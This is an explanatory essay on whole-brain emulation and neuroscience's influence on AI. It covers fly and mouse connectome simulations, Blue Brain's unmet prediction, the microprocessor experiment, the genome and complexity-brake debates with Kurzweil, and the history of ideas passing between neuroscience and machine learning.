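The most successful model of this kind is also one of the simplest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of a female fruit fly's whole brain, using a connectome for the wiring and the same equations for every neuron. Incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage then leaks back toward its resting level. If it crosses a threshold first, the neuron fires. The equations are

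τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

where v is the voltage, v₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and g is the incoming signal. The constants τₘ and τₛ, 20 and 5 milliseconds, set how quickly the voltage and the signal fade. A neuron fires at −45 millivolts, resets, and ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. When a neuron with n synapses onto another one fires, it adds 0.275 × n millivolts to the other's g, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver signals to it at the same moment.

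Real neurons vary much more than this. But the team took nearly all the values from earlier models and recordings, and adjusted only the 0.275. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would activate the motor neuron that extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, so that response is not a prediction. The team then used the model to predict which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and confirmed most of these predictions by manipulating the neurons in real flies. Changing the 0.275 by 30% made little difference.

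This is the best evidence so far that researchers can learn a lot from a map with few additions, but it mostly concerns short paths from a sense to a movement. The simulated brain is silent until stimulated, whereas a real one is always active. The simulation also leaves out learning, electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

The result also depends on which map the researchers use. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, reproduced the sugar response on Shiu's map almost exactly, but found it about half as strong on a newer map of a different female. In Minnick and colleagues' model of the second fly, the proboscis neuron fired only 1.9 times a second, compared with about 90 on Shiu's map under the same stimulation. The two flies seem unlikely to have differed this much in their actual response to sugar. The software that detects synapses probably explains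 some of the gap, since in one class of neuron it found only about a fifth as many output synapses on the newer map as researchers had found in an earlier fly.

In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) measured this problem in the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Changing only the synapse-detection software altered the same fly's measured wiring about 80% as much as the wiring differed between the two most similar flies. They also trained networks on each version of the wiring to remember a heading. Changing every connection strength by 1% increased the networks' errors from typically below 1° to between 10° and 28°. A trained network moved to another fly's wiring without retraining did little better than guessing.

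This fragility probably comes more from the training than from the fly, since the fly's own compass drifts only gradually in darkness. Shiu's model tolerated much larger changes. But tuning a model until it works on one map may teach a researcher very little about the animal.

### Giving the wiring a body

The newer fly maps include the nerve cord, so researchers can connect models built from them to a simulated body. Minnick and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from one of these maps and kept Shiu's settings. Before connecting the network to a body, they chose 15 pathways whose functions biologists already know and wrote down what would count as success. Seven pathways met that standard, and these stopped working when the team shuffled the connections.

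The failures showed what the map lacks. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fiber triggers an escape jump, partly through an electrical link to the jump muscle's motor neuron. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, and the signal didn't get through until the team added the electrical link by hand. Steering failed because some steering neurons work by suppressing activity in the legs on one side, and the simulation had no background activity to suppress. These neurons turned the simulated fly the wrong way. Once the team supplied some background activity, one type turned the fly correctly when activated on either side.

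With the network inside the body, twenty simulated flies explored nine arenas with 32 odor sources behind walls and reached 95% of the sources. With the wiring scrambled but each neuron's number of connections unchanged, they reached 18%. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg movements from a slightly different starting direction, with its senses disconnected, it reached 2%.

The wiring supplies only a small part of the navigation. The researchers wrote a rule that compares the odor on the fly's left and right and calculates a turn. The network contributes one number, called the valence, which sets whether and how strongly the fly approaches the odor. In one arena, the team disabled the mushroom body, the region that produces this number, and the flies found none of the three sources. The team then replaced the region's more than 4,000 neurons with a fixed valence of 1.44,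 close to the normal value, and the flies found all three.

Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a published odor-navigation model of this design and concluded that the navigation came from the handwritten rule. The comparison with scrambled wiring, which produced a valence of only 0.11, still shows that the real wiring carries a signal to approach, but this is a much smaller achievement than finding a way around walls.

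Muñoz Arias also tested two complete maps, one of a female fly and one of a male, without such help. The simulated flies extended the proboscis to sugar and resisted a push on a leg, but they couldn't stand, walk on six legs or fly stably. He had to add engineered controllers for walking and flight. Signals from the simulated brain could then steer these controllers.

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits from maps of two male flies, adjusting only three network-wide settings in each simulation. Both real and scrambled wiring produced a rhythm, and some scrambled networks were more rhythmic than the real ones. So a walking-like rhythm is weak evidence that a model has captured anything about the fly.

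The real and scrambled networks differed in how well opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint, alternated. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, one real network scored 0.31, and no scrambled version exceeded about 0.15. The other real network scored 0.17, compared with at most 0.08 for scrambled versions. When the team swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the alternation disappeared. The wiring seems to contain part of the pattern for moving a leg, though nobody has made it coordinate all six legs.

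### The flies that played video games

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated body. But in its technical account, the company said the walking came from slightly modified versions of existing controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues answered about two weeks later with a "digital sphinx," as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. They connected a fly's body to a worm's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, signals from the fly's joints go to the worm's sensory neurons at random. Another network, trained to copy the walking of real flies, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walks much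 like a fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't explain the walking. If a trained network can produce a fly's walk from a worm's connectome, doing the same with a fly's connectome doesn't show that the fly's wiring matters.

The same problem affects most of the demonstrations that followed the publication of the male fly map in September 2026. Within days, programmers had connected the map to games including Minecraft, Doom and Beat Saber. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes software engineer Alex Wormuth's version of Doom, in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons and a program translates the resulting activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. A short clip of Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64 showed Mario repeatedly flying into a wall.

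The Beat Saber fly had in effect memorized a routine, though it looked more skillful because the game requires players to slice blocks in time with music. Mineault (2026), who writes about neuroscience and AI, reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the fly's creator said it was overtrained on one song, didn't work on others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or used standard machine learning methods to adjust the connectome itself. Mineault thinks that in such cases the connectome "is beside the point." He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

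Scientists also train networks that use a fly's wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a network that uses the connectome as its layout and was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to control a simulated fly. Such work can show whether evolution has found layouts that are useful for machine learning, but early results are mixed. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions one experiment in which the male fly's wiring beat scrambled versions on two artificial tasks, and another that found no consistent advantage. Whatever the results, a network that learns a task through retraining is not a copy of the fly.

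### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. Its neurons are much more detailed than those in the fly models, with branches divided into many compartments.

But nobody has a connectome of a mouse's whole cortex. The team built the model from databases of cell types and of the long-range connections between regions, so it reproduces the statistics of a mouse's brain but not the wiring of any particular mouse. It averages about 2,900 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 4,400 in the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that researchers have mapped.

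The published images show the simulated cortex at rest. The model has no body, and the announcement describes no behavior and no comparison with a mouse's performance at any task. The simulation does show that computers can now run a detailed model of this size, which is why Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute says that "the door is open." His colleague Tadashi Yamazaki calls it "only the first step." The institute hopes scientists will use the model to study how seizures and Alzheimer's disease spread, and it could be useful for that even if it can't do anything a mouse can do.

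Simulations with simplified neurons have been even larger. Zanichelli and colleagues mention models that approach the scale of a human brain, and treat them as tests of the hardware. Such a model can have as many neurons as a person but no human abilities, because it lacks the connections that would produce them.

### The human brain that was ten years away

The neuroscientist Henry Markram made the best-known promise to simulate a human brain. In 2005, he started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, with an IBM supercomputer. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that his team could build a human brain in ten years.

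Markram planned to fill the gaps in the data with rules. His team recorded from neurons in slices of rat brain, sorted them into types, measured how often each type connected to the others, and then generated a circuit with the same statistics. In 2015 they published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimeter of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue.

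By then Markram also led the much larger Human Brain Project, for which the European Union had announced a billion euros in funding. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticized the project's management and narrow aims and threatened a boycott. A mediation panel largely agreed with them in 2015. The project replaced its leadership, and Markram lost his executive role. It also moved away from simulating a whole brain and toward tools for researchers.

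Neither the Human Brain Project nor Blue Brain produced a working model of a human brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, around two-thirds of it from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, and personalized brain models that doctors have tested in planning epilepsy surgery. It also worked on neuromorphic computers. Blue Brain, which had separate Swiss funding, closed at the end of 2024 after extending its simulations to millions of rat neurons.

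Markram's prediction failed, but it's harder to say what the failure shows about his method. The European project changed its goal after two years and got much less than a billion euros, so its defenders can reasonably say that nobody carried out the original plan. Still, more money probably wouldn't have made the prediction come true on time. In 2009 the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome. Markram lacked the measurements to check whether a human circuit generated from statistics was wired correctly, and a faster computer wouldn't have supplied them.

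### A chip that neuroscientists couldn't explain

Blue Brain tried to copy the brain, whereas Kurzweil mostly hopes that researchers will find principles of how the brain works in the data. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested that hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor that engineers already understood completely.

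Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and built a simulation from it. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on this simulation and treated the three games as the chip's behaviors. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

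First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neurologists learn what parts of the brain do by studying patients with brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out basic operations that aren't specific to any game, though a researcher might mistake the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong for "Donkey Kong transistors."

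Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The switching of some transistors followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though their job is not to represent brightness. When Jonas and Kording searched for patterns across the whole chip, they found a few real signals, such as the clock that keeps its parts in step. But none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result, which is roughly the explanation an engineering student would give.

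Critics of the comparison point out that a brain isn't much like a processor. Engineers build processors from a few kinds of part, and one broken transistor can stop the machine. Brains have many types of specialized cell and usually keep working when some of them die. Methods that look for specialized cells should therefore work better on brains, and they do work better in the fly. Minnick and colleagues note that most of the neurons carrying commands from the fly's brain to its nerve cord trigger a particular behavior when activated.

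Running games on the chip also made the test harder for the methods. A neuroscientist studying vision starts with simple images, such as bars and dots. The equivalent for a chip would be to run very short programs, such as one that only adds two numbers, and compare what changes in the chip. Neuroscientists also combine methods and test hypotheses, whereas Jonas and Kording mostly applied each analysis separately.

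These objections are good, and the experiment doesn't show that neuroscience can't explain the brain. But the chip is far simpler than a brain and the data were perfect, so the failure can't have been due to a lack of data. Kurzweil's schedule depends on better scans leading to working principles fairly quickly. The experiment is a reason to doubt that they will, because the researchers needed better ideas about what to look for.

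### Why more recordings may not be enough

Recording a living animal's brain and adjusting a model until it matches the recordings may not fill the gaps in a brain map. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings, in which researchers watch the brain without interfering, often can't determine a model's settings.

For example, suppose neurons A and B always fire together and both connect to neuron C. Each time they fire, C's voltage rises by 10 units. The connections might contribute 5 units each, or 9 and 1, or 14 and −4 if one of them is inhibitory. All three models match the recordings perfectly, but they predict very different results if B dies. A longer recording won't help as long as A and B keep firing together. To find the right model, an experimenter has to make A fire alone.

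In a real brain, this ambiguity involves thousands of inputs to one cell, and researchers rarely have a map and recordings from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experimenters to activate neurons systematically and measure the effect on all the others. This is realistic for a worm, but nobody can yet do it for every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person.

A model can also match its data without copying the processes that generated them. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the person's style and opinions convincingly. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer, whereas a true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

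### Why the models don't learn

Most of these models keep the strength of every synapse fixed, because nobody knows the rules by which it changes well enough to model them. Some changes last less than a second and others last for years, and the longer-lasting ones depend on chemistry that wiring diagrams don't show. Because mapping destroys the brain, researchers can't map a circuit, let the animal learn something and map it again. In the laboratory, they have found rules that fit particular patterns of artificial stimulation, but those rules may not hold during ordinary life.

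Minnick and colleagues gave their simulated fly one added rule that weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body whenever a simulated dopamine signal arrived. In real flies, these synapses store associations with odors. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of an odor. After six sessions that paired the odor with the signal, none did.

The simulated flies avoided the odor even if the punishment signal had come without it, so they had not learned to associate the two. About two-thirds of the cells that should respond to particular odors were firing all the time, which left the flies with nothing specific to associate with the punishment. The team fixed this by reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. After that, only the flies that had experienced the odor and the signal together avoided the odor. The team knew what to aim for because biologists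 had already found that 5 to 10% of these cells respond to an odor in a real fly.

A human emulation with fixed synapses might still use what the person had learned before the scan, much as a language model answers questions with fixed weights. But it could not form lasting memories or master a new skill, so it would lack one of the most important human abilities.

### Can people copy a brain without understanding it?

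Supporters of emulation have a good reply to Jonas and Kording, which is that the simulated chip played Donkey Kong using only the wiring and a rule for how a transistor switches. Nobody had to explain the game, or even the processor, to make the copy work. Supporters expect the same of a brain.

The fly model provides some support for this. In real flies, a bitter taste suppresses the feeding response to sugar. Minnick and colleagues expected their model to get this wrong, because the most direct connections from the bitter-sensing neurons mostly excite the feeding neuron. They wrote down that prediction before running the model, but bitterness suppressed feeding in the model, as it does in real flies.

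But engineers know how a transistor behaves and can treat all 3,510 on the chip as simple switches. Neurons differ from one another in ways that researchers can't yet read from a map. In the fly, the software that predicts which chemical a neuron releases got one important cell type wrong, so those cells excited their neighbors instead of inhibiting them. When a copy fails, someone also has to find the faulty part. Minnick and colleagues could add the electrical link for the escape jump and turn down the overactive synapses because decades of experiments had shown what a healthy fly does. Nobody has such detailed knowledge of how most of the human brain should behave.

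So copying a brain requires a great deal of knowledge about cells, although the reply is right that it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues propose getting that knowledge from worms, flies and young zebrafish first, by mapping, recording and stimulating neurons in the same animals until a model behaves correctly in situations its builders didn't tune it for. Researchers could then learn which details matter and apply what they learned to larger brains, where they can't measure everything. A model of a worm or fly that passed such tests would be much better evidence that human emulation is near than another fall in the cost of mapping a neuron.

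## What neuroscience has revealed of the brain's algorithms

Kurzweil's preferred route to human-level AI requires neuroscientists to soon find the algorithms that brains use. Nobody knows how many there are, and guesses range from one to several hundred. Researchers have good evidence for a few, and one of the best supported is a learning method that computer scientists had already developed independently.

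### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil argues that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple because the genome that specifies it is small. A human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, each one of four chemical bases. A letter takes two bits to record, so the genome comes to 6.4 billion bits, or 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, and one sequence, Alu, appears hundreds of thousands of times. In his Edge essay, Kurzweil removes the repeats and is left with 23 million bytes, which he says is less than Microsoft Word.

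A description of the brain's wiring would be far larger than the genome. It takes about 37 bits to identify which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to, so a list of 100 trillion connections would fill roughly 460 trillion bytes. That is more than half a million times the size of the full genome (Kurzweil says a million) and 20 million times his estimate of the compressed genome. The genome therefore can't list the connections. Kurzweil concludes that it specifies processes that start with a lot of random wiring and then organize it as the person encounters the world.

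The exact figure is doubtful. By 2010 Kurzweil was giving 50 million bytes and calling the compression lossless, but the copies of a repeated sequence have become different over millions of years, and a file that kept every difference would be much larger. A better reason to think the true figure is small is that natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of human DNA, or some 80 million bytes, and that has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain.

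The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the argument in 2010, after reading a press summary of a talk by Kurzweil. The neurologist Steven Novella describes the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* and mostly sides with Myers. Myers objects that a genome isn't a blueprint. Genes specify proteins, and a brain forms as huge numbers of proteins and cells affect one another in a growing embryo, so someone could know the whole sequence and still have no idea what those interactions would produce. Novella adds that development also depends on experience, since the visual cortex needs visual input and the language areas need exposure to speech. He thinks it makes no sense to talk, as Kurzweil does, about the brain's complexity before it interacts with its environment.

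All three agree that researchers have to study brains, and Kurzweil never said that anyone could work out the brain's design from the genome alone. They disagree about whether a small genome means a simple design. Language models, like brains, combine a short design with a great deal of experience. The code that trains one can fit in a thin book, while the finished weights take up hundreds of billions of bytes, and most of the difference comes from the training text. Novella's point about experience therefore does little to weaken Kurzweil's argument, since engineers can give a machine experience too.

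Myers's point is stronger. The training code is short partly because it runs on computers and standard software that engineers understand. The genome similarly relies on a living cell, which biologists understand much less well. A short procedure can also be hard to find. Backpropagation fits on a page or two, but researchers had been building artificial neurons for decades before they used it successfully. The genome argument gives some reason to think people could eventually understand the brain's design, but no reason to expect them to do so by a particular date.

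Kurzweil also argues that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Novella accepts that modules are repeated but points out that each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and body, and that these connections matter. Novella considers the primary visual cortex the easiest case, because its neurons form a grid that matches the field of view, which makes their job fairly easy to guess. There is no similar grid to show how a pattern of connections stores a word's sound, spelling and meaning.

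### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, argue that brain science can't advance as fast as Kurzweil predicts. Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, supported brain research and founded the Allen Institute, whose brain mapping and simulations appear above. He and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, say that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they typically need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They call this the "complexity brake." They also say that major discoveries come at irregular intervals and sometimes make researchers rethink what they thought was settled.

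Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, largely repeating the genome argument. He thinks Allen and Greaves overestimate the job because they treat every brain structure as needing its own explanation, when much of the brain repeats a few patterns. He has also often cited the Human Genome Project, which many people thought was falling behind until better technology let it finish years early.

Novella thinks the genome project is a poor comparison, because the last tenth of a genome is about as hard to read as the first, while other problems get harder as researchers progress. He suggests, using figures meant only as an illustration, that each 1% improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If research tools also doubled in power every year, they would take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful. Each 1% would therefore take about 3.3 years, and the last 30% would take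 a century, even though the tools were improving exponentially. If every step were equally hard, the same tools would finish that 30% in a few years.

Nobody has measured which case describes brain science. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) says that Allen doesn't give enough support for his claims about the pace of progress, and that people would need more comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI to evaluate them. Kurzweil can plot scanner resolution, but he too has no graph of how much of the brain people understand.

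The available evidence is indirect. An analysis of 500,000 neuroscience papers, described in The Transmitter's *What a bird’s-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience*, sorted them into 175 clusters, on subjects from the movement of a single kind of receptor to consciousness. Allen and Greaves would expect this many specialties, though most of them draw heavily on one another. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looks back at essays from 2014 and finds that atlases, tools and models have improved greatly since then. But he says that, with one conspicuous exception, neuroscientists still analyze their data with tools much like those they had in 2014. This suggests that data has been growing faster than ideas about how to interpret it.

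Novella's own example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, which was improving slowly by 2010. Within a few years, neural networks trained on large amounts of data made it far more accurate. The slowdown had come from the limits of the older methods, so a field can appear to be hitting a complexity brake when it needs a different approach.

According to AI Impacts' outline of his argument, Allen also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an equivalent of the brain from scratch by 2045, because AI research seemed far from succeeding and subject to the same complexity brake. But the AI systems of 2026 came from that approach, and their makers didn't need the deep scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought essential. So although the complexity brake is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's plan for the brain, it doesn't give us much reason to think human-level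 AI is far away.

### One learning algorithm or many

Kurzweil told Edge that reverse engineering the brain would involve hundreds of regions, each with different methods. Some researchers are much more optimistic and think the cortex, which handles much of perception, language and planning, runs one learning algorithm everywhere. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed this in the 1970s because the cortex looks so similar throughout. The engineer Jeff Hawkins popularized the idea in a 2004 book.

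In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain learns most of what it does with a general-purpose learning algorithm. His best evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to see. There is similar evidence from humans. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes mainly in areas that sighted people use for vision. Others have learned a crude form of sight from a device that turns camera images into patterns on the tongue.

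The rival view, popularized by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, is that evolution built the mind from many specialized programs for jobs such as recognizing faces, finding food and choosing mates. Its supporters can point out that the same areas do the same jobs in nearly every human brain. Cannell's side replies that the nerves from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places in everyone, so each area gets the same training from person to person. The ferrets fit this explanation well, although they didn't see as well with their rewired cortex as they would with a normal visual cortex. That may be because the surgery was crude, as Cannell suggests, or because the visual cortex has some built-in specialization.

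Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at MIT, gave a more cautious answer when Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked him whether the brain might use only a few basic algorithms. Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, separate three claims that people often mix up:

- All areas of the cortex perform the same computation from moment to moment.
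- All areas learn by the same rule, though they may end up performing different computations.
- All areas communicate in the same way, though their learning rules and computations may differ.

Marblestone thought the first claim was the least plausible and the last the most plausible. The second can be true without the first. In an artificial network, for example, backpropagation adjusts every weight by the same rule, yet different parts of the network end up doing very different things.

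He also had reasons to doubt that the cortex is as uniform as it looks. Evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copy. Hands and feet, for example, grow from related genetic programs but differ in important ways. Similar differences between areas of the cortex might not show up in existing brain maps, and in 2016 no detailed maps compared different areas. The cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that researchers have since mapped is all visual, so it can't show whether areas for hearing or planning follow the same design.

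Even if the cortex were uniform, researchers would still have to explain the rest of the brain, including the hippocampus for memory, the basal ganglia for choosing actions and the thalamus for routing signals. Marblestone guessed that there might be 20 or 30 fundamental processes in all, which he called a small number because researchers could hope to understand each one and how they interact. He called the whole question open, and it still is. Researchers even dispute whether "algorithm" is the right word. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether brains compute at all. That dispute matters less to engineers, who can use a procedure that works even if the brain does something different.

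The success of language models makes the hypothesis more believable in one respect. A single learning rule, applied to one kind of network and a vast amount of text, produced abilities that people had expected to need many separate programs, so general intelligence may not require hundreds of designs. But this is evidence about what machines can do, and evolution may have built the brain differently.

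The number of procedures also affects how much forecasters can infer from progress so far. If there are 300 and neuroscientists have found ten in 50 years, human-level AI by this route looks very distant. If only one procedure is important, a laboratory might find it next year, and forecasters could infer little from the lack of success so far about when that will happen.

### Learning like a brain without understanding one

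The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people can build brain-like AI long before they understand the brain. He expects the details of how neurons work to be extremely hard to explain, even in simple animals. For example, scientists have spent decades studying a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters, and its mechanism is very complicated. But its output is a rhythm, which a programmer can produce with a line of code.

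Byrnes thinks the same is true of human intelligence. An engineer needs only the method by which the cortex learns, and can then let the machine learn for itself, without decoding the enormous amount that an adult brain has learned. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than a full explanation of a worm's nervous system. People know roughly what intelligence does, such as holding conversations and inventing things, whereas any quirk of a worm's neurons might help it survive in some rare situation or might do nothing at all.

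Machine learning strongly supports the distinction. Engineers who train a language model know exactly how it learns, but can explain only a little of what goes on inside it afterward. Neuroscientists' failure to explain a microprocessor is also less discouraging if nobody needs to explain how a fully developed brain works.

The brain's learning rules are among the things neuroscientists know least about, which weakens Byrnes's argument and is why most working models of animal brains leave them out. Researchers have suggested several ways that neurons might achieve something like backpropagation, but they have not settled on one. Byrnes may be right that learning methods are far simpler than learned brains, but they could still take a long time to find. He expects a vague understanding of the cortex to develop into human-level AI within a few decades, but he calls this a gut feeling that many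 neuroscientists don't share.

### Which field had the idea first

If brain research drives AI, important ideas should appear in neuroscience first and in AI later. Some did, but others went the opposite way.

| Idea | Where it began | What happened in the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Neuroscience, 1943 | Engineers built simple networks in the 1950s |
| Convolutional network | Studies of the visual cortex, around 1960 | Fukushima's network, 1980; widespread success from 2012 |
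| Kalman filter | Engineering, 1960 | A model of how people sense their own movements, 1995 |
| Learning from errors in predicted reward | Computer science, 1980s | An explanation of dopamine signals, 1990s |
| Attention in language networks | Machine translation, 2014 | Theories of how the brain might do it, from 2023 |

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are the best example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a certain angle in one spot, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a layered network. Yann LeCun and others later trained such networks with backpropagation.

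In a convolutional network, one small pattern detector slides across the whole image. This saves a great deal of computing. A layer of 40,000 units, each connected to every pixel of a 40,000-pixel image, needs 1.6 billion weights. A detector that covers a five-by-five patch needs only 25, because it reuses the same weights at every position.

The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) lists the design of convolutional networks among the ways the brain's architecture inspired machine learning. The credit is fair, but engineers would probably have thought of the design eventually, since an edge looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. It also became so successful only after about 50 years, when fast chips and large collections of images were available. A network doesn't need this design to resemble the visual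 cortex. *Embodied NI 2024* (2024), a set of lecture slides, cites a study by Conwell and colleagues in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, predicted activity in the visual cortex about as well as convolutional networks did.

Reward prediction went mostly in the other direction. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns by comparing its predictions at successive moments. If V is the reward that the program expects from now on, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, the error is

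δ = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment).

The program raises its earlier prediction when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative. Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method in a program that became extremely good at backgammon by playing against itself.

Then Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice shortly after a signal such as a light. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore the discount, δ is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice before training, when the monkey expects nothing. After training, the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the light. It is then 1 − 1, or 0, if the juice arrives and −1 if it doesn't. The neurons' activity followed the same pattern. They fired at the juice before training and at the light afterward, and they fell below their normal rate when the expected juice didn't come. In the 1990s, researchers who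 knew the algorithm recognized the pattern.

This is one of the best explanations of a brain signal that neuroscientists have, and they might not have recognized it without the algorithm. According to the writer Ruby Balcombe, Sutton had discovered a trick that evolved more than 500 million years ago. He drew on psychologists' experiments on how animals learn, so the idea came partly from studying behavior, which doesn't require scanning the brain.

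*The promise of NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay, adds two more examples. One is the Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity, such as a spacecraft's position, by predicting it and correcting the prediction with each new measurement. NASA engineers adopted it because it suited the small computers and irregular readings on a flight to the Moon. Thirty-five years later, cognitive scientists found that it predicts how people judge the position of their own hands in the dark.

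Attention lets a network give more weight to the words most relevant to the one it is processing. Neuroscientists had included a similar mechanism in a 1998 model of vision, but machine learning researchers neglected it. In 2014 translation researchers developed attention independently because their networks performed poorly on long sentences. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on attention and drops recurrence, the loops through which a network feeds its own activity back to itself. Brains have many such loops, and the essay argues that copying them had held language networks back.

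### Does AI still need neuroscience?

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), Harvard cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman concludes from cases like these that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, "but ideas flowed mostly in the other direction." He argues that engineers learn which methods work by trying to solve a problem, and that the methods that work well often turn out to be good models of the brain. He suggests looking for convergence instead of looking to the brain for inspiration. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, the method is probably on the right track. Even convergence has been hard to establish, since as of 2024 nobody had conclusive evidence that the brain implements either the Kalman filter or attention.

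A citation analysis suggests the same. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (Duarte, 2026) finds that neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. Duarte, himself a neuroscientist, says that how recent AI achievements work owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience.

One reply, in The Transmitter, is that citations understate neuroscience's influence on AI because people also carry ideas between fields. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to make neural networks work, studied psychology, and Demis Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience before founding DeepMind. The objection is reasonable, but it is hard to say what such people would have missed without that training. Claims that neuroscience inspired AI can also be too generous. Another essay in The Transmitter credits the brain's random misfiring for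 dropout, a training technique that switches off artificial neurons at random. But dropout's inventors compared it in their own paper to sexual reproduction, which keeps genes from depending too heavily on particular other genes.

Other researchers accept much of this history but expect the future to be different. Anthony Zador and colleagues argued in 2023 that neuroscience has long been an essential driver of AI and could bring about its next revolution. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories says that "true brain-inspired algorithms are right around the corner" because scientists finally have full connectomes, better recordings and computers large enough to test theories of the brain and reject the bad ones.

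Aimone has a point about timing. The first map of a whole adult fly brain came out only in 2024, so it is too early to conclude that such maps will contribute nothing to AI. There is also plenty left to learn from the brain, which needs very little power, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists data and energy efficiency among the brain's possible lessons for AI. But these lessons would improve machines that already work without them. David Sussillo, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI at Google, Meta and Stanford, puts the benefits in a different order from Kurzweil. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) summarizes his interview as saying that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still help AI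 in the long term.

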